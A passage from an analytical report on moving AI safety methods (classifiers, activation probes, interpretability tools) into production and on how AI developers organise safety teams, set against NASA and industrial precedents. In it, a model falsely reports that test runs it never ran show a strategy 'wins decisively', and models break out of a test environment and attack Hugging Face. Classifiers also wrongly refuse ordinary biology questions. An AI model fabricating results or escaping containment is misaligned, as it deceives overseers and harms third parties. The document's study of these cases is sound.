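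The last step raised the refusal rate from 0.036 to 0.050 percent. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would mean 5,000 refusals instead of 3,600, some of them correct. Anthropic accepted this in return for a much cheaper system. However, the systems protected different Claude models, and a difference this small may not mean much. The gain in security over the third system is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 1.7 expected at the third system's rate.

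Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", in which a system normally judges conversations without affecting what users see. This lets a company measure refusals before they affect any customer, a kind of test that factories can rarely run on a new coating.

The paper also lists who did what. Three people were the core developers of the probe, and two of them, Andrew Persic and Jordan Abderrachid, were also among the 14 who built the software to run the probes and classifiers. Another colleague helped monitor the classifiers on real traffic. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the 2025 paper, wrote most of the new one. The researchers stayed with their method into production, much as Ana would by taking her coating to the factory. The list doesn't make clear whether any of them changed departments or managers to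 do so.

### After the launch

The classifiers needed more work each time Anthropic released a more capable model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". The biology classifier flagged almost every biology question, including ordinary ones about health, and the system passed these to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

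Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology questions going to the weaker model by about 85 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* had described a small trial of the same remedy 19 months earlier, in which researchers found harmless subjects that a classifier wrongly refused, added them to the constitution and retrained the classifier. Anthropic therefore knew how to reduce wrongful refusals when it launched Fable 5, but had to repeat the work for the new model.

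Speed also mattered. Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 went off the market after the American government imposed export controls in response to a jailbreak. They returned around 1 July with a new classifier that stopped the jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

Users also objected to a safeguard they could not see. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for hiding Fable 5's restrictions on developing advanced language models and decided to make them visible. Users wanted to know when a restriction had been applied, so an accurate classifier would not have resolved their complaint.

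In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published with the model, described cybersecurity classifiers that raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. They still blocked some harmless work because the new model was better at hacking and the company wanted a wider margin of safety. Szulanski put routine use at the end of a transfer, after a period of fixing problems, but these classifiers need fixing again with each stronger model.

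### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes performed about as well as a Gemini model asked to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Long inputs were the biggest problem. Some users send Gemini hundreds of pages at once, and probes trained on short requests made many more mistakes on these. Training on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The researchers instead changed how a probe combines its scores, so that the result depends on the most suspicious passage rather than an average over the whole text. One of the new designs, trained only on short requests, had a test error of 2.53 percent, compared with 2.38 percent for a probe trained on long ones.

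False alarms were the other concern, because a request from someone defending a network looks very like one from an attacker. Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily when they set the probes' thresholds. They also tested a rule for calling in a language model:

- If the probe's score is below a lower threshold, allow the request.
- If it is above an upper threshold, flag the request.
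- If it falls between the two, ask a Gemini model to decide.

The best version sent about 8 percent of requests to the Gemini model and made fewer errors than either the probe or the model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The new designs did little against attackers who adapt to the defence, so a probe addresses cost more fully than security.

Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini. The paper's seven authors thank a separate group, Gemini Introspection, for that work and say they collaborated with it. They name 15 members, none of whom is an author. This looks more like the joint projects Google described in 2012 than like a single team that invents a method and runs it. The paper doesn't give the date the probes went into service or the design Google chose, so the time from research to product is unknown.

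The method has also spread to Reflection AI, where Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) drew on the Anthropic and Google papers to build a probe for one of the company's models. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, they name three obstacles to wider use. Probes are less accurate than language models, they often cannot tell a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it, and developers have to build them into the software that runs the model. To address the second obstacle, they labelled each part of a conversation separately. Their probe slowed the model's output by only 0.6 percent in a test with 64 simultaneous users, although it needed an extra processor.

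Collins found that nobody had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, but written sources may have been enough here. The mathematics of a probe is a universal task because the same formula works on any company's model. The rest of the work is local, since each company has its own software, rules about what counts as misuse and mix of users. The three obstacles mostly come from these local differences. The Reflection AI researchers may also have talked to people at the other companies, and a list of references would not include those conversations.

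### Looking inside a model before release

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations represent, and Anthropic has begun to use their methods when it assesses a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the assessment, lists "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass" among these concepts.

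For the models that followed in July and September 2026, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activations at one token in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues had published the method earlier that year. A Claude-based program applied it to conversations that other monitoring had marked as worrying, to find places where the activations did not match what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

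In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in test runs, although it could not run code. The description of its activations at that point included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

The method could go into use within months because an assessment has fewer requirements than a product. The method only has to work on selected conversations, so it can be slow and expensive, and a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't block a customer's request. It is harder to say what the method changed, because Anthropic concluded that none of the findings pointed to a significant problem with the model and released it. People responsible for the assessment used the method, which counts as transfer if they are an operating group, but this is a weaker result than a safeguard that acts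 on every conversation.

### A method that lost to a simpler one

Sparse autoencoders have been less successful as safety filters. In 2024 Anthropic researchers published a study of classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's concepts instead of raw activations. Cunningham and colleagues cite this study, but their production probe uses raw activations, and they don't explain why.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team did explain a similar decision, to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. After putting a great deal of work into them, the team reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes were better at recognising harmful requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data. Two of its members, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, co-authored the Gemini paper, which appeared less than a year later.

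The researchers had compared their method with one that needed fewer resources and chosen the one that worked better, though managers might count this as a failed transfer. Anthropic later found a use for sparse autoencoders in assessments. Similarly, IBM rejected the product for which Hursley had designed its control store, but later used the control store in System/360.

### Why these cases give no transfer rate

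| Method | From paper to use | Who built it and who ran it | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | 2017 to January 2022 | Two of the six original authors also worked on InstructGPT | Adapting it to text; lost ability on language tests |
| Anthropic's classifiers | January to May 2025; much cheaper version by January 2026 | Some developers also built the production software | Computing cost; wrongful refusals |
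| Gemini probes | In use by January 2026, start unknown | Researchers worked with a separate production group | Errors on long inputs; false alarms |
| Natural language autoencoders | Within 2026 | Researchers published the method; Anthropic does not say who ran the assessment | Little, because it runs on selected conversations |
| Sparse autoencoders as filters | Published in 2024; absent from Anthropic's 2026 system | Researchers at both laboratories studied them | Google DeepMind found linear probes more accurate |

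Four of these five methods went into use, but this 80 percent rate may not hold for safety methods in general, because successes are much easier to find than failures. Companies readily announce a safeguard that protects their customers and have little reason to announce one they dropped. Four adoptions would be a transfer rate of 40 percent if the laboratories finished ten safety methods in these years, but only 2 percent if they finished 200.

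It is also unclear what counts as one method. *Constitutional Classifiers++* could count as one result that Anthropic adopted or as three that it combined: reading questions and answers together, working in two stages, and using a probe.

The cases cannot show which arrangement works best. Researchers worked closely with production staff on the Anthropic and Gemini safeguards, but they may have done the same on methods that nobody used. To find out, a laboratory would have to list every safety method its researchers finished in a year, note who worked with the product team on each, and check two years later which were in use.

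## Safety teams inside and outside model development, 2020–2026

Policy documents, interviews with staff and a lot of press coverage show where AI developers place their safety staff and to whom those staff report.

Some of these staff supply methods, such as Anthropic's classifiers and Google's probes. Others judge whether a finished model is safe enough to release, and some do both. Ana has only ever supplied methods. If the dishwasher company also asked her whether the new heater might start a fire, it would matter a great deal whether the heater team's manager set her salary. Independent checking means that a system's safety is judged by people who do not answer to those building or selling it.

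### Four placements

Google DeepMind has a separate research team that studies the risks of future systems, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Under the same head, the Gemini Safety team trains the current Gemini models to behave safely, so the company has something like a laboratory and a production group side by side. Two councils review the work. In 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led one and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the other.

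Anthropic's Safeguards team is closer to an embedded team. *Building Safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a group of policy specialists, engineers and investigators who advise the staff training each model, test it before release and watch for misuse afterwards. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. The company gave that post to Jared Kaplan, who was already its chief science officer.

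Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules and reviews sensitive cases, such as a system that could injure someone or affect their legal position. Appointed staff in the engineering and sales groups, whom Microsoft has called "champions", help their colleagues follow the rules and refer difficult cases to the office. In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time.

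OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under one executive in July 2026. On paper, its 2025 Preparedness Framework provides a further layer of review, but everyone involved before the board works for the people who want to release the model. A group of employees examines the evidence about a dangerous capability and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

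### What responsible-AI staff could change

The best evidence about specialists inside product groups comes from interviews, many of them done before ChatGPT, with people who worked on fairness, privacy and similar problems. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many of the organisations acted only under pressure from journalists, customers or regulators. Some practitioners volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and it seldom counted towards their performance targets.

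Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about 25 technology workers, most of whom had the task of getting ethical principles into products. They describe three obstacles:

- Product teams organised their work around launches, and an ethical concern could delay one.
- Companies rewarded results that staff could measure, and it is hard to put a number on harm that did not happen.
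- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the specialists depended on.

The specialists had little formal power, so raising a problem was a personal risk. Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. These professionals could not order product teams to make changes, so they built reusable tools and procedures and looked for arguments that product managers would accept. It helped to argue that regulation would require a change or that the change would make the product better. Concerns that fitted neither argument were much harder to get across, such as when a feature worked well and broke no law but still seemed wrong to the specialist.

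These are small samples of people who agreed to talk, and the product managers might have described the same meetings differently. None of the studies measured what share of recommendations the product teams adopted. Their findings agree, though, and a case at Microsoft shows the same limits. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers put the company's principles into products. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that the company had cut the team from about 30 people in 2020 to seven, and then laid off those seven. An executive had told staff that Microsoft was moving the work into individual product teams. Former members said they had warned that an image generator could imitate living artists and had proposed blocking artists' names, but that the company began testing it publicly without doing so.

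Microsoft kept its central office throughout, and the former members had reasons to be bitter. But their account resembles what Ahlawat and colleagues heard. In both, the specialists could advise on the design but had no say over the launch.

The interview studies mostly concern ordinary harms. Staff who work on catastrophic risks may have more influence, because their companies publicly commit to particular tests and chief executives talk about the risks in public. OpenAI's record suggests that this has not protected their teams from reorganisation.

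### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2023–2026

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups. Leike blamed the company's priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Kahn wrote later that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. If so, the team lacked the means to produce many findings that managers might have wanted to overrule.

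OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. According to Fortune (2024), the team's economic research went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. He had found OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too tight. He also described a problem with internal checking, writing that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation when you work closely with its people every day.

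A month earlier, on 25 September 2024, chief executive Sam Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote OpenAI's stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had recently moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". Five months later, he told colleagues that he was leaving.

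On 10 July 2026 Zeff, a reporter at Wired, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too, after a reorganisation. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

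The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report on 17 August and added OpenAI's reply the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety.

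The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. In both, senior staff divide the work by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They differ over whether several specialists with the same boss are still a team. The difference is partly one of wording, but it could matter in practice, because a model that is moderately good at both hacking and biology may pass two separate reviews and still worry somebody who sees both results. Jain could be that person, if she has time alongside everything else she manages. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI also still had a Head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year. The August statement, as Constantin quotes it, does not mention that post.

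Other experienced people left in the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led safety teams. Allen had warned against changing a project's staff, manager and reporting line at once, and OpenAI nearly did that with its safety work. The damage may be slight if most of the specialists under these leaders stayed, since they know the models best. But new leaders need time to learn which engineers will answer an awkward question honestly, and OpenAI has seldom kept its teams unchanged for long. Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment about sixteen.

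### The case for putting safety inside development

Chen argued in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, and that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches.

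Suppose a safety review takes three weeks. That is about 12 percent of the time between releases if a company releases a model every six months, and half if it releases one every six weeks. The company can shorten the review, delay the release or start the review while the model is still in training. Only people who work closely with the training staff can review a model well during training.

Safety staff can also change more when they are involved early. If they are there during training, they can ask for different data, whereas if they first see the model a week before launch, they can recommend a filter or a delay. Roberts made much the same case for bringing factory engineers into the laboratory before a transfer.

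Close contact with a model can reveal problems that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that none of the existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored access for some users.

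An outside evaluator with the old tests would presumably have missed those failures too, which is a reason to involve people who see the model at work every day. It does not show that they had to report to a research executive, because OpenAI could have given a separate safety team the same access.

### The objection

Under the new structure, the safety teams report to Glaese, and she reports to Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article, treats this reporting chain as the most important part of the change. The executive who hears that a model is not ready is now also responsible for the research that produced it. Even if he suppresses nothing, employees who expect a finding to be unwelcome may soften it, or decide that a borderline result isn't worth mentioning, before anyone senior sees it.

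No published account shows that Chen or Glaese has blocked a safety finding. The objection is based on incentives and on what happened in other organisations where the people checking the work depended on the people doing it.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI added an insider's account. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He was not a programmer. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his job as explaining the model builders' work to the interested public. This made him a boundary spanner and gave him a good view of how each launch went.

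In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, a safety employee who had resigned from OpenAI wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company could not take enough care while it "sprints from one launch to the next". He also faulted what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable.

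He pointed to an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned something from both this attack and the failures described in its own article, but those failures had come to light during limited internal use, while the attack harmed another company.

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants by planning slowly and having several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In a later interview, he called for government regulation modeled on that of nuclear power or aviation.

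This supports only part of the objection. Robinson's main complaint was about haste and culture, and a safety team that reported directly to the board would still have to rush if the company kept the same schedule. He was also only one employee, who knew the launch reports well but perhaps less about the technical work behind them. But three years earlier, Ali and colleagues had found the same pressure from launches, so the pressure is unlikely to be just his impression.

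### What NASA changed after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers suspected damage while the shuttle was in orbit and asked for photographs of the wing, but managers never obtained them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report of August 2003, looked beyond the individual managers. Safety staff had attended the meetings and stayed largely passive. Their organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money, so the programme was in effect paying for its own inspection. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would

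1. set the shuttle's technical requirements and alone decide on exceptions to them,
2. decide which unexpected events counted as anomalies,
3. verify that the shuttle was ready to launch, and
4. get its money from NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

The second power, deciding what counts as an anomaly, matters because it determines what people investigate. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. An AI developer faces a similar choice when a model does something odd in testing.

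NASA had received similar advice after the loss of Challenger in 1986, when a presidential commission called for a safety office reporting directly to the head of the agency. NASA created this independent office, but years later the Columbia board found that it had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

In 2005, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA first made named experts personally responsible for particular technical standards. It soon switched to having engineers with technical authority work alongside a project while a separate part of NASA pays and manages them. If one of these engineers disagrees with the project manager, the dispute can go up a separate chain of command as far as the head of the agency.

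Before Discovery's launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they opposed flying because foam might again come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely.

One safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right, since a bad risk can still turn out well. But he and the public knew about the objection when he decided. In 2003 the engineers' concerns had stopped several levels below the top. The reform could ensure that a warning reached the administrator, but it could not force him to delay the launch.

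AI developers would find parts of NASA's approach hard to copy. NASA had detailed written requirements for the shuttle, so its technical authority could check whether a part met them. AI developers have fewer agreed standards, and an authority that decides on exceptions to rules has little to do until those rules exist. NASA also had no competitor about to launch a better shuttle, although it was under heavy pressure to finish the space station on time.

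### Replies to the objection

After Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and test systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson might well see most of these measures as more trial and error.

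Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. The safety teams answered to a research executive by then, which suggests that the merger had not made honest results impossible.

However, this is only one case, and it came at an unusual time. The Hugging Face attack had happened less than three months earlier and OpenAI was expected to go public, so it had strong commercial reasons to avoid another incident. A clear failure on a test is also the easiest kind of finding to report. The objection is stronger for results that need interpretation, when somebody has to say that a model passed but that she doesn't trust the test. Outsiders cannot see how many such doubts reached Chen, or how many doubts employees kept to themselves.

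Independent evaluators also tend to know less than employees because companies decide what outsiders may see. An evaluator with two weeks and a limited version of the model may miss problems that an employee would find quickly. Being independent of a company's managers is less useful when those managers control the evidence. In August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the Hugging Face attack on the same day, but OpenAI had still not disclosed some information, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

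A flaw reaches the person who decides about a launch only if somebody finds it and then reports it plainly. With f for the chance that a checker finds a given flaw and r for the chance that she reports it once found, the chance that it gets there is f × r. Some invented figures show how the two can pull against each other:

| Checker | Finds the flaw (f) | Reports it plainly (r) | Flaw reaches the decision-maker |
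|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist who answers to the developers | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Outside evaluator with limited access | 45% | 95% | 43% |
| Specialist in the team who answers to a separate office | 75% | 90% | 68% |

The specialist and the outside evaluator do almost equally well, for opposite reasons. A company that used both would hear about roughly 66 percent of flaws if their misses were independent. That assumption is optimistic because some flaws are hard for everyone to catch.

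The last row, which is close to NASA's later arrangement, does best here only because the figures are based on the assumption that a specialist keeps nearly all her inside knowledge when she gets a different boss. StarCo's experience is a reason to doubt that, because its developers kept their desks when they joined a central unit and still seemed to lose touch with what the products needed. A checker may lose less than a developer would, because her work depends more on knowing how the product can fail than on knowing what customers want.

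Jonas Schuett proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers in 2023, in which an internal audit team would report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. The auditors would be employees, so the company could show them confidential work, but they would not depend on the managers whose work they were judging. The board would still have to be willing to act on the team's findings.

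### How far the industrial comparison goes

Each placement has a rough counterpart among the arrangements that industrial companies tried:

| Placement | Industrial counterpart | What the counterpart suggests about supplying methods | Who can overrule a checker placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety research team | A central laboratory such as Ana's | Time for long-term work, but results may never reach a product | Leaders who control its budget and the launch |
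| Specialists in product groups | Dev, the coatings specialist; Intel's engineers on the production line | Methods fit the product, while long-term work suffers | The product's manager |
| Central office with contacts | The appointees in Nochur and Allen's study | Contacts may use a method without spreading it | The product's manager, unless the office can stop a launch |
| Merged research and safety group | StarCo's developers who stayed in their business units | More of the work gets used | The executive in charge of both |

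The comparison is reasonable for supplying methods. A probe or classifier has to fit another group's software and budget, as Ana's coating has to fit the factory's oven, and people who share a manager with that group are more likely to learn about those limits early. OpenAI's merger reverses what StarCo did, so if StarCo's result carries over, more of OpenAI's safety research should end up in its models. But StarCo's developers had reported to the managers of particular products, while OpenAI's safety teams now report to research. That brings them closer to the people who train models, but not necessarily to those who run ChatGPT.

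Nochur and Allen's appointees could persuade colleagues only by the merits of a technology, whereas Microsoft's contacts can also say that a company rule requires a change. This advantage probably helps with anything the rules cover, but for everything else the contacts must rely on merits too.

The comparison does not hold for independent checking, which none of the transfer studies measured. They count a transfer as successful when the receiving group uses what the laboratory sends, but a checker may be most useful when she tells that group something it does not want to hear. If one of StarCo's engineers had shown that a product was dangerous and the company had cancelled it, the records would have shown no invention in use. Managers' ratings could be an even worse measure, because a manager may give the highest marks to the checker who causes the fewest delays.

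Some of what helps transfer technology may even make it harder to check. A shared identity helped Kane's groups take up good methods, but it may also make it harder for someone to tell her colleagues that months of their work should not go on sale. Moving people with the technology has a similar drawback. After a year at the factory, Ana knows more than anyone about how her coating fails, but she has also spent that year persuading people to use it. The company should certainly ask her what could go wrong, but it should probably ask someone else whether the heater is safe to sell.

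Morton's arrangement at Allentown is the closest industrial match for NASA's technical authority. It gave Bell Labs engineers the daily contact of embedded staff and the backing of a separate employer. But it is unclear from Morton's rule whether an engineer could have stopped a batch from shipping if he thought it was unsafe.
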